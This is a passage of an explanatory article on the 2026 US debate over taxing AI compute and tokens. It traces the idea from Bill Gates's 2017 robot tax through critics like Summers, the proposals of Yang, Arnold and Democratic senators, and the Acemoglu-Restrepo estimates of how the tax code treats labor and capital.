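# The US debate over a compute tax on AI in 2026

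## What a compute tax is and what was reported in May 2026

A compute tax is a tax on the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence, or on the equipment that provides that power. The United States has no federal compute tax. The idea reached a wide American audience in early May 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published an explainer. MIT's *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026), a short notice that repeats the Journal's headline, dates the article to May 6.

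According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), a summary of the Journal's report published the next day, the Journal found that a growing number of economists, investors and policy advocates were taking the tax seriously as fears of job losses from AI grew. Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots was a forerunner of the idea. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, told the Journal that six months earlier people would have heard about a compute tax "only in very select circles", but that it had become "much more mainstream in the last three months".

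Andrew Yang, the entrepreneur and former presidential candidate, supported the tax. Moneywise's *‘AI is going to gut white-collar employment’* repeats his complaint to the Journal that the biggest AI companies pay taxes "nowhere near commensurate" to the value AI will generate. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, was also favorable, though guarded. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, quotes him as calling the tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, omits "to consider", which makes the quote sound closer to a recommendation.

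Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argued against the tax. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, suggested that repairing the existing tax code could do more good. Even Korinek expected the tax to raise only "a little bit of money", too little to make much difference, according to Albrecht, who quotes him from the same article. The Journal had found rising attention to the idea, but of the five people whose remarks these accounts repeat, only Yang and Johnson favored it.

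Taxing AI also came up abroad, though not always because of the Journal. On July 5 the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报) published the commentary *向“AI员工”征税？* (2026), roughly "Tax 'AI employees'?". A 13-page report on industrial policy from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prompted the commentary, which noted that most earlier proposals had dealt with companies and capital, for instance a higher corporate income tax on AI firms.

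### From the chip to the customer

Compute means processing power, and for AI most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. Developers build a model by running huge amounts of text through those chips, which is called training. The finished model then uses compute whenever it processes a message and produces a reply, which is called inference. For example, a furniture retailer might use a model to answer a customer's email asking where her sofa is. The model takes in and puts out text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and AI companies price much of their service by the token.

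Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 emails a day and each email and its reply total 500 tokens, for 5 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $4 per million tokens, the retailer's daily bill is $20, and a 10 percent tax on the value of the tokens adds $2. Congress could instead charge a fixed 40 cents per million tokens, which would also add $2. Both would be excise taxes, which are taxes on a particular good, service or activity. The tax base, or what the rate applies to, is dollars of sales for the percentage tax and the number of tokens for the fixed charge. If the price of tokens halved and the retailer's use stayed the same, the percentage tax would raise $1 a day, while the fixed charge would still raise $2.

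A tax on the retailer's tokens is only one option. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalog from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts taxes by who would pay them. Most would be collected somewhere in the supply chain between the chip and the customer.

| Link in the chain | What a government could tax | Who would send the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Imports or exports of AI chips; purchases of computer equipment | Chip importers and exporters; data center operators |
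| Data center | Electricity, property, purchases or gross receipts | Operators and owners; cloud providers |
| Model developer | Revenue from AI, tokens sold, windfall profits | AI companies |
| Business user | Tokens bought; the replacement of workers by machines | Firms that use the models |
| Consumer | Digital goods and AI services at the final sale | Usually the seller, who adds the tax to the bill |

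According to PYMNTS, the Journal used "compute tax" for two different designs. One would tax companies that operate data centers, and the other would tax businesses and consumers based on the tokens they use. The second is more precisely a token tax. Albrecht, the chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, credits Korinek and his co-author Lee Lockwood with the clearest way of separating the two, as a tax on the stock of equipment and a tax on the flow of services it produces. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, however, assumes that even a tax on data center operators would probably be based on tokens.

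The choice mainly affects where the tax applies. A tax on data centers covers machines in the United States, whoever their customers are. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a surcharge on inference at the point of sale because it would collect money where people use AI rather than where the servers are. Under their design, the furniture retailer would owe tax on its emails even if the model ran in Canada.

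The tax's incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of it, is still unsettled. If Congress taxed a data center's electricity, the operator could raise its prices, the developer could charge more per token, and the retailer could add a little to the price of a sofa. If competition kept one of these companies from raising prices, its owners would absorb the cost. Albrecht expects the burden of taxing equipment to fall on workers through lower wages, because investors can take their money elsewhere.

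### Three aims under one name

Supporters want the tax for different reasons. They disagree about which reason should come first, according to Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*, another summary of the Journal article.

One aim of a compute tax is to raise revenue. The Reason Foundation calculates that individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than three-quarters of US tax revenue. If AI takes over work that people now do for wages, those taxes will raise less, and a tax on computing could replace part of the lost revenue. Yang would send the proceeds directly to ordinary people. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, would spend them on a mass employment program (*Tax AI to Create Jobs*, 2026).

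Existing taxes already bring in money from the AI boom. Marsden (2026), in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*, reports that California raised its revenue projections by $53 billion over three budget years, and that capital gains from AI stocks were a large part of the reason. But that income depends on the stock market and could vanish in a bad year.

Johnson wants to slow automation. A compute tax with that aim would work like the tax of several dollars that many states and localities put on a pack of cigarettes, which succeeds when people buy less. The Reason Foundation makes this comparison in order to reject it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists other reasons to want less AI or slower AI besides displaced workers, including environmental pressure on the towns around data centers and the systemic risks of rapid development at the frontier.

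Another reason for a compute tax is to tax workers and machines more evenly. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax rate at 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment. This gap can make a machine cheaper than a person even when it does the job no better. According to Ginn's *Don’t Tax Capital—Or Compute*, the investor John Arnold wants to shift taxes from labor to compute, partly to limit a backlash against AI. Congress could narrow the gap with a compute tax, or it could cut payroll taxes instead.

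The aims of a compute tax conflict. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI destroys its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. If the furniture retailer pays the extra $2 a day and keeps using AI, the Treasury collects the tax, but the clerks who used to answer the emails are still out of work. If the tax is high enough that the retailer rehires the clerks, the Treasury collects nothing on the tokens, though it does collect income and payroll tax on the clerks' wages. A tax meant only to ensure even treatment would be set at the rate where the tax code favored neither the clerks nor the model, and that rate might not raise much money or save many jobs.

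### What the critics object to

Restrepo objects that a tax on all computing would also raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, warns that the tax would slow productivity growth, which the Congressional Budget Office already expects to average only 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035. ITIF also expects the tax to push data centers to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. It doubts that the tax base is in danger, because it calculates that labor's share of national income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. It considers mass unemployment extraordinarily unlikely because it estimates that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation.

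Albrecht objects that compute is an input to other products, so a tax on it would cascade through everything firms make with it. He adds that any legal definition of taxable compute would be either easy to avoid or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. The Reason Foundation thinks it is too early to rewrite the tax code for an economy that may never arrive. A critic in Bloomberg's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* calls an AI excise tax regressive because companies would pass it on to consumers. Michel rejects the premise that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labor.

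The force of some objections depends on the kind of tax. A levy on data centers could push companies to build them abroad, but that risk is much smaller for a surcharge on tokens that American customers buy. Drug researchers would pay more under either tax. ITIF's argument about the tax base, even if it is right, does not rebut the case for using the tax to slow automation.

### How mainstream the idea was

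Taxing AI was already under debate before the Journal's article appeared. A week earlier, on April 29, Bloomberg's editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) argued against new taxes on AI services and investments, an approach it described as "gaining support."

Politicians followed within weeks. On May 27, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts declared in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (Warren, 2026) that "it's time to tax AI". Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026) reported that her plans covered data centers and unrealized stock gains, a much broader tax base than compute. Casar's article came out a day later. In August, Wyden (2026), a white paper from the Oregon senator, proposed taxing the data center network and removing its existing investment incentives, citing energy prices and workforce upheaval among its reasons.

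All three are Democrats, and in late June Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) still attributed the proposals to "some progressives". Michel, however, sees a consensus across the parties, and cites President Trump's wish that AI firms "give something back to the public". But the tax Trump announced in November targets American companies that build data centers in other countries (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). It would make computing in the US relatively more attractive, which is nearly the opposite of what Johnson intends.

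Economists' views had changed less than the headlines suggested. According to an account reproduced on TaxProf Blog, the conventional wisdom among economists is that taxing machines and software hurts workers by depriving them of the tools that make them productive. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged that view in December 2025, arguing that advanced robots and AI would undermine it. By the spring of 2026, whether to tax AI could fairly be called a mainstream question, since senators, editorial boards and well-known economists were arguing about it in public, but Trammell and Patel's position was still a dissenting one.

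Congress had not passed a compute tax by early December. The states had gone further, though mostly for other reasons. Virginia adopted a tax of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centers use. *AI带来高电费账单* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, calls it the first tax of its kind in the country. The state capped revenue from the tax at $600 million a year, which it would reach at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours.

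Virginia chose this over ending the sales tax exemption for data centers, which would have cost the companies more than $1 billion a year, according to an industry estimate reported by 李 in *美国13州推进取消数据中心税收优惠* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Four other states had ended or suspended their own tax breaks by early August. Sales tax can add a lot to the price of computing. At a rate of 7 percent, it raises the cost of equipment for a one-gigawatt AI data center from $40 billion to about $43 billion, and the owner pays the tax again when replacing the chips, roughly every five years. State governments took these measures mainly because of household electricity bills and lost sales tax revenue, and automation was a minor concern.

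## From Bill Gates's robot tax to taxes on AI computing

Much of the 2026 argument over compute taxes repeats a 2017 argument about taxing robots in factories and warehouses. In February of that year, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the news site Quartz that governments should tax companies' use of robots. The transcript is in *Bill Gates* (Delaney, 2017).

Gates began with a worker who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory. The government collects income tax and Social Security tax on that income. If a robot takes over the work, Gates said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." He hoped automation would free people for work that was badly short of staff and needed human empathy, such as caring for the elderly, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs. He thought a country would be better off with its workers in such jobs, but could not afford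 to lose the income tax from their old factory jobs.

Delaney asked whether the tax could avoid discouraging innovation. Gates replied that governments should be willing to "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat" to give them time to learn which communities automation hurt most and which retraining programs worked. He expected machines to become good enough at warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at roughly the same time, within 20 years. He preferred a tax to a ban on particular kinds of automation.

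Gates did not name a rate and left the tax base vague. Delaney had asked about a tax on installing a robot, which a company would pay once. Gates answered by comparing a robot tax to income tax, which suggests a charge for as long as the robot works.

### Summers and the other critics

Gates's proposal drew heavy criticism, according to CBS News' *The backlash against Bill Gates' call for a robot tax*. The best-known critic was Lawrence Summers, the Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary. In *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (2017), Summers agreed with Gates that job losses were a grave problem but disagreed with nearly everything else in his argument.

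Summers saw no reason to single out robots. Airport kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also let companies produce more with fewer people, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. He doubted that any group of experts could separate labor-saving activities from labor-enhancing ones, or that the Internal Revenue Service could apply the distinction if they did. He added that innovators capture only a small part of the benefit from their inventions, so the case for subsidizing new machines is as good as the case for taxing them.

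Summers's main argument was that a robot tax could keep a country from producing more. He gave the example of 50 people who can build robots that do the work of 100. The other 50 people could then produce something else, but a high enough tax would stop anyone from building the robots, and the country would go without that extra output. Summers would let companies build the robots and then use taxes and transfers to protect the workers they displace. He compared the robot tax to a tariff and called it "protectionism against progress". He also warned that taxing technology would drive production offshore.

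The example shows that a prohibitive tax is wasteful, but Gates had asked for a tax that would slow adoption "somewhat". It also assumes the government will compensate the losers, which is a separate political decision. Gates and Summers wanted to spend money on similar things. Summers listed retraining, wage subsidies, infrastructure and possibly public employment, all of which would require tax revenue.

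Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, objected in 2017 that a robot tax would reduce investment and growth, and that it would also reduce hiring and slow wage growth wherever robots complement people (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). He based this on "the data we currently have", so his conclusion may not apply to different machines.

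Others accepted Gates's diagnosis but proposed another remedy. *Taxing robots* (2017), a survey of the debate by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, described the options of cutting payroll taxes to make human workers cheaper and spreading income from capital more widely. Malcolm James, who taught accounting and taxation at Cardiff Metropolitan University, thought the word "robot" was a distraction. He told the Washington Examiner, in *Is it time for a robot tax?*, that the tax would fall on the capital businesses employ and might help reverse a long shift away from taxing capital.

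### A dropped clause in Europe and a smaller credit in South Korea

The European Parliament had considered a robot tax and dropped it before Quartz published the interview. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had drafted a resolution that dealt mostly with other matters, such as who is liable when a robot causes an accident. In an early version, described in Digital Watch's *Draft report of the European Parliament proposes 'civil law rules' for robots*, Delvaux suggested that companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could base taxes and social security contributions on the figure.

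The committee's final text was more cautious. In *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2017) wrote only that a tax on a robot's work, or a fee for using and maintaining a robot, "should be examined" as a way to fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs. The full Parliament left out that passage, along with a call for debate on a general basic income, when it adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017) on February 16.

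Delvaux complained to Prodhan (2017), a Reuters reporter, that her colleagues "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, was pleased because it believed a robot tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017). The stakes were lower than either side implied, because members had only voted down a suggestion to study a tax, in a resolution the European Commission was free to decline.

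The South Korean policy often called the first robot tax was a reduction in a tax break for companies that invested in automation equipment. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reported in August 2017 that President Moon Jae-in's government planned the change. The break let a company subtract a percentage of its investment from its corporate tax. According to *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion article in The Korea Times, the rate fell from 3 percent to 1 percent for large companies and from 5 percent to 3 percent for mid-sized ones, while small firms kept their 7 percent.

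Under these rates, a large manufacturer that spent 1 billion won on robots would save 10 million won in tax instead of 30 million. The change had the same effect as a 2 percent rise in the price of the robots, so it probably altered few investment decisions. The government was also still subsidizing automation. An industry source quoted by WARC, a marketing information service, conceded that the plan was "not about a direct tax on robots" but considered it a similar kind of policy.

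Whether South Korea raised the cost of automation depends on what its proposal is compared with. HRD's *Korea takes first step towards levying robots* explains that the country's tax credit for automation was due to expire at the end of 2017, and that the government proposed extending it to 2019 with smaller benefits. Companies would get less than before, but more than if the credit had expired.

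### Why the robot tax stalled

Calls for a robot tax continued after Gates's interview. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), which opposes the idea, described them as "a veritable tidal wave". Economists have also used models of the economy to calculate the best rate for a robot tax. But a tax office would first have to identify the robots, which these models treat as a defined quantity.

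Suppose the furniture retailer from the earlier example runs a warehouse with six mechanical arms, a conveyor belt and a program that plans the delivery routes. If Congress charged $5,000 per robot, the retailer might owe for six robots, or for one if a single controller runs all the arms. Manufacturers would soon sell the arms as one machine. The conveyor belt may replace more workers than the arms do, and the route planner is software with no physical form.

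European lawmakers ran into this problem without solving it. In its resolution, the European Parliament noted the need for a generally accepted definition of "robot" and suggested that a smart robot should have "at least a minor physical support". Delvaux told EU Reporter that robots were physical machines with sensors, and her examples included self-driving cars, drones and toys. A tax based on that definition could cover toys but not software that replaced a bookkeeping department. A wider definition also had opponents. Heney (2017), in *European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*, reported that the trade group EUnited Robotics wanted people to stop using "robot" for a wide range of artificial intelligence.

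A government could tax the layoffs robots cause instead of counting robots, but it would then have to establish the cause of each layoff. Suppose the retailer installs its robot arms in March and dismisses ten people in June, after a spring of poor sofa sales. It will attribute the dismissals to the poor sales. A competitor might dismiss nobody and stop replacing workers who retire. Another might buy no robots, lose its customers to the automated firms and close. Its workers would have lost their jobs to automation, but the company would have had no automation to tax. Delvaux's early idea of reporting the robots' contribution to a company's results has the same weakness, because the arms, the people who run them and the retailer's reputation earn the profit together, and any division among them is arbitrary.

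Gates's standard of "a similar level" did not settle the amount either, because a robot has no salary from which to calculate the tax. Social Security and Medicare taxes on a $50,000 salary come to $7,650 a year, counting both the employer's and the employee's share. The tax on a robot that works three shifts might be three times as much, or it might fall each year as newer models made the robot's work less valuable.

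### Automation with a meter

AI sold over the internet removes part of this difficulty. When the retailer uses a model to answer customers' emails, it buys no machine that an inspector would have to classify. The provider runs the model in a data center and already counts the tokens to bill the retailer. A government can tax that bill, or the data center's electricity and equipment, without deciding what a robot is. It can also collect from a fairly small number of providers and data center operators, whereas a robot tax would have required visits to every factory and warehouse. How well tokens measure computing is a separate problem.

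A retailer's bill for AI tokens does not show whether the model replaced its clerks or helped them write better replies, so Summers's question of how to tell labor-saving from labor-enhancing technology is as hard to answer as it was in 2017. Most compute taxes avoid the question by taxing both uses alike, which makes them easier to collect but leaves them open to Restrepo's objection about drug discovery. Summers's warning about offshoring also still applies, at least to taxes on data centers.

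Tokens also fit Gates's original standard badly because they are so cheap. Suppose a clerk answers 100 emails a day and earns $160. The Social Security and Medicare taxes on that wage are about $24, more than the $20 the retailer pays for the model to answer all 10,000 of its daily emails. To replace the payroll taxes on the 100 clerks who would otherwise do the work, the government would need to collect about $2,450 a day, a tax of more than 12,000 percent. If each email took ten times as many tokens as the example assumes, the rate would still be above 1,200 percent. Even after paying the $2,450, the retailer would spend far less than the $16,000 a day that the clerks' wages would cost, so the tax would not bring the clerks back.

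A token tax would also miss physical robots that run on their own chips. A warehouse arm of this kind sends nothing to a data center, so nobody is billed for its tokens. A government that wanted to tax both AI software and physical robots would still need to define a robot.

By 2025 people were discussing robot taxes and taxes on AI computing together. In September 2025 an opinion article in The Korea Times noted proposals in South Korea, the United States and elsewhere for a robot tax "or even a 'token tax'", and called the argument for them "as simple as it is wrong".

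In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont revived the term "robot tax" in Washington. Sanders was the senior minority member of the Senate committee that handles health, education and labor, and his staff published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report that recommended a robot tax on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. The staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, but they produced the figure by asking ChatGPT to assess occupations, which is weak evidence for a forecast of this size. The report matters more for broadening the term "robot tax" to cover software that did office work as well as factory machines. Sanders followed the report with a bill in 2026.

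### Gates returns to the tax in 2026

On August 26, 2026, Gates returned to the subject in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026). He called for a plan to get through what he considers a turbulent era, including a tax on AI tokens and robots. He wrote that employers pay payroll tax when they hire someone but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot right away. In 2017 he had worried mainly about the tax revenue lost when a worker's job disappears, but now he also blamed the tax code for encouraging companies to eliminate the job.

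Gates had also changed his mind about which jobs would go first. In 2017 he had pointed to warehouse work and driving, but he now expected sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to go first. He also expected "smart" robots to start competing for some physical tasks in fields such as construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. He proposed spending the tax revenue on retraining and a stronger safety net, whereas in 2017 he had talked mostly about paying people to care and teach.

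Gates still expected the tax to slow the move away from human labor only "a little". Elsewhere in the essay, he worries about a $20-an-hour worker losing a job to a $10-an-hour robot. A tax would have to double that robot's hourly cost to remove its price advantage, which may be why he did not promise more.

In 2017 Gates had called taxation a better way to handle automation than banning some of it, but in 2026 he wanted to do both. He proposed keeping some work that machines could do for people, and called it "Human Reserved". He told GeekWire that he had been using the chatbot Claude to work through ways to raise the reserved share of work to 40 percent. He had also become more pessimistic about technology in general. In the 2017 interview he had warned against letting fear of innovation outweigh enthusiasm for it. In *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026),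 a New York Times interview reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said he did not like suggesting that innovation "may be a net negative", and added, "But that's where we are."

Gates now conceded that the tax is inefficient, as critics had said. He argued that they overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a country enriched by AI can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. This is a better reply to Summers than any Gates gave in 2017. The displaced workers in Summers's example receive compensation but may not get another job, and a person can reasonably want both. Gates offered no tax rate from which to estimate the cost of the inefficiency.

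In November, *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* (Pringle, 2026) reported that Gates also thought a tax on billionaires would be necessary to deal with inequality in the AI era. That is closer to Summers's recommendation to let the economy grow and then redistribute the gains.

Gates also wrote that the token tax should be targeted so that it does not slow "purely beneficial" uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper. He had not set this condition for the robot tax. A hospital might use one model both to help doctors with diagnoses and to replace its billing clerks. To exempt the first use and tax the second, the IRS would have to sort the hospital's tokens by purpose. In 2017, Summers doubted that the IRS could administer that kind of distinction.

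## Taxing workers more than machines, and the case Arnold and Yang build on it

Like Gates, Andrew Yang and the billionaire investor John Arnold blamed the tax code in 2026 for favoring machines over workers. Both want to move taxes off workers and onto AI, but they differ over what to do with the money.

Arnold proposed shifting taxes from labor to compute in a social media post. According to Ginn, an economist who opposes the proposal, Arnold argued that the shift would give average voters more visible benefits from AI and so limit a coming backlash. The money would pay for lower taxes on work, and Ginn mentions no new spending program. A June commentary in Fortune (2026) groups Arnold with fellow billionaire Mark Cuban among people whose ideas range from taxing labor at a lower rate than capital to taxing tokens and compute.

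Arnold's reason is political. Even Ginn accepts that politics could "turn ugly fast" if workers believe AI is enriching investors while the government keeps taxing wages. Some leaders of AI companies also fear a backlash. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, advised billionaires to support a good tax on AI wealth, because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

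If the aim is for voters to notice, it matters which tax Congress cuts. An employee who earns $80,000 pays $6,120 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes, about $235 from each two-week paycheck, and the employer pays the same amount. The employee would see a cut to their own half on the next pay stub. Cutting the employer's half would make the employee cheaper to keep, but the employee might not notice for years. The first cut better serves Arnold's political goal, while the second better serves the goal of saving jobs, at least in the short run.

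### Yang's campaign

When a CNBC anchor asked Yang in March 2026 what to do about layoffs, he said the government should stop taxing labor and start taxing AI, because "we generally tax things we want less of." *Tax the Bots*, his blog post about the interview, credits Amodei with the specific proposal, a "token tax" of 3 percent of an AI company's revenue. Yang thinks the tax could raise billions of dollars quickly and help fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

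Yang kept up the campaign with an op-ed in April and another CNBC interview on June 4. Richmond (2026) reports in *AI CEO On CNBC* that Yang admitted in June that his own wireless company, Noble Mobile, was replacing junior employees with AI. In August he proposed $15,000 for families, according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026).

Yang promises both to end taxes on labor and to give everyone a new income, but each dollar from the token tax can pay for only one of these. The 3 percent rate he cites would fall far short of replacing taxes on labor. Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, according to *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’* (Angelo, 2026). To raise that much, a 3 percent tax would need about $87 trillion of AI revenue, more than twice the annual output of the US economy.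 A basic income would be similarly hard to fund.

The usual objection to taxing AI companies is that America would fall behind China. Yang replies that he expects the competition to depend on how well models can improve themselves and whether any company can build a lasting lead, not on the last dollar spent. He adds that Chinese and American AI are already separating into two spheres of influence.

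His first point is only partly convincing, because models that improve themselves need computing power, which costs money. But a 3 percent tax on revenue is modest. A developer with $50 billion in sales would owe $1.5 billion, and its research computing would be exempt because nobody buys it. His second point is more convincing for sales in the United States than for sales in countries where American and Chinese companies compete for customers.

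Yang also argues that the politics are easy, since only 26 percent of Americans view AI favorably and one AI company is asking for the tax. He concedes that legislators are wary because the AI lobby has collected $185 million. The industry is also divided. In August, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed Gates's proposal to tax robots and tokens (Fortune, 2026).

### How much federal revenue comes from work

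Arnold's and Yang's proposals both draw on the argument that Congress should shift taxes from wages to the owners of capital because AI will shift income the same way. The argument also holds that most federal revenue comes from taxing work and that the tax code makes hiring costlier relative to buying equipment. OpenAI and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla make similar arguments. According to an April article in Fortune (2026), OpenAI warned that the revenue from wages that supports Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and housing assistance could collapse.

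The premise about revenue is somewhat overstated, because wages probably supply most federal revenue but less than three-quarters of it. The Reason Foundation's figure of more than three-quarters adds individual income taxes to payroll taxes, and individual income taxes also cover dividends, capital gains and much business profit. Many companies pay no corporate income tax because their owners report the profits on their personal returns. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) calculate that companies subject to the corporate income tax earned 93 percent of corporate profits in 1980 and 61 percent in 2018.

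The revenue lost would also depend on whose jobs disappear. People who earn $100,000 or less contributed only about 15 percent of income tax revenue in 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center figure that Angelo cites. If AI replaced clerks, the main loss would be in payroll taxes. Replacing well-paid lawyers and engineers would reduce income tax revenue much more.

### An $80,000 employee and an $85,000 program

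Suppose the furniture retailer pays a bookkeeper $80,000 a year. The employer's payroll tax of 7.65 percent adds $6,120, for a total of $86,120. A software company offers to do the same work for $85,000. The retailer saves $1,120 by switching, but without the payroll tax it would save $5,000 by keeping the bookkeeper. Because of the tax, the country spends $85,000 on work that a person would do for $80,000. The income tax does not change which option is cheaper, because the retailer can deduct either cost in the year it pays.

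The payroll tax changes the retailer's decision only if the software costs between $80,000 and $86,120. At $60,000, the retailer would switch even without the tax. Zak Kidd, a technology founder who wants states to tax each task a humanoid robot takes over from a person, gave Angelo the example of a hotel that replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a $2-an-hour robot. The employer's payroll tax on $28 is $2.14, so the robot would still be $26 an hour cheaper if Congress abolished the tax. The tax difference matters most for mediocre automation, which costs only slightly less than a worker. If AI becomes as cheap and capable as Yang expects, the tax difference will affect fewer and fewer decisions to replace workers.

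Michel, a tax specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts that the payroll tax discourages hiring even in close cases. Economists generally assume that workers bear the employer's half through lower pay. On that assumption, abolishing the tax would eventually raise the bookkeeper's salary to $86,120, and the software would still be cheaper. This is a good objection to the example over the long run, but it is weaker in the year or two after a tax change, because salaries adjust slowly, and for minimum-wage workers, whose employers cannot cut their pay to offset the tax.

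### Measuring the gap

Supporters usually cite tax rates of 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment. These figures come from Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson. One of the co-authors, Pascual Restrepo, told the Wall Street Journal that he opposed a compute tax.

To estimate the tax on labor, Acemoglu and colleagues added the 15.3 percent payroll tax, including both the employer and employee halves, to an average income tax of about 10 percent for people below the top 5 percent of earners. They then adjusted for untaxed benefits such as health insurance, assuming that workers value each dollar of these benefits at 65 cents. This gave a tax rate of 25.5 percent on total compensation, or 33.5 percent if the public benefits people lose when they take a job are included.

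For capital, they estimated how much an investment has to earn, after wear and tear, to leave investors with the return they require. The effective tax rate is the share of those earnings that goes to the government. They made separate estimates for equipment, software and buildings, for different kinds of company, and for investments financed by borrowing or by issuing shares. Borrowing lowers the rate because companies can deduct interest, and it can turn the tax into a subsidy. The average rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law.

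The labor rate is a share of everything the employer pays for the worker, while the capital rate is a share of the profit left after deducting the machine's wear and tear. Most of a machine's price covers the cost of making it, including the wages and payroll taxes of the people who built it. A gap of 20 percentage points between the two rates therefore does not give a machine a 20 percent cost advantage over a person.

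The gap alone does not prove that the tax code is biased, because economists generally want lower taxes on whatever shrinks most when taxed, and many of their models assume that investors would withdraw almost without limit if capital were taxed. Acemoglu and colleagues used recent studies of wealth taxes to argue that capital responds to taxes about as much as labor does. They also assumed that workers lose about 15 percent of their earnings when they lose a job, which is a reason to favor employment. On these assumptions, the best tax rates are 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital. They still find a bias against labor when they assume that capital is considerably more responsive, but how much capital responds remains their main disagreement with economists like Albrecht, who think that capital moves easily.

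The paper also estimates the effects of an "automation tax", under which a company automates a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than the tax rate. These are the predicted changes from the economy of the 2010s:

| Reform | Employment | Labor share | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax of 10.15 percent | +1.14 percent | +1.93 points | −0.10 percent |
| Automation tax of 12.9 percent, with the capital tax cut from 10 to 8.39 percent | +1.59 percent | +2.44 points | +0.16 percent |
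| Automation tax of 13.07 percent, with the labor tax cut from 25.5 to 24.89 percent | +1.96 percent | +2.54 points | +0.20 percent |
| Best rates on labor and capital, with no automation tax | +4.02 percent | +0.78 points | +0.44 percent |

In an economy with 160 million workers, a 1.14 percent rise in employment means about 1.8 million more jobs. Output hardly changes because the tax stops only the automation that would save companies little money. In the bookkeeper's case, the retailer would switch only if the software cost less than about $77,400.

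These results support a compute tax less than they seem to. The automation tax applies only where machines take over tasks that people do comparatively well. A compute tax would also raise the price of tasks that machines should do, such as forecasting the weather. The second row of the table shows that Acemoglu and colleagues would cut taxes on capital in those tasks. If Congress could set ordinary taxes on labor and capital correctly, Acemoglu and colleagues would have no automation tax. Restrepo can therefore believe that the tax code favors machines and still oppose a tax on computing.

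The estimates also come from a model of the economy before chatbots, and the model depends on recent automation having done little for productivity. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, illustrates this with grocery store self-checkout machines. Acemoglu and colleagues would count the machines as displacing cashiers without making anyone more productive, but the Tax Foundation objects that this leaves out the useful work cashiers can do instead. Cashiers in the model can in fact move to other tasks, but wages fall and some people stop working. AI may raise productivity much more than self-checkout machines do, which would weaken the case for an automation tax.

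### Bonus depreciation and the 2025 tax law

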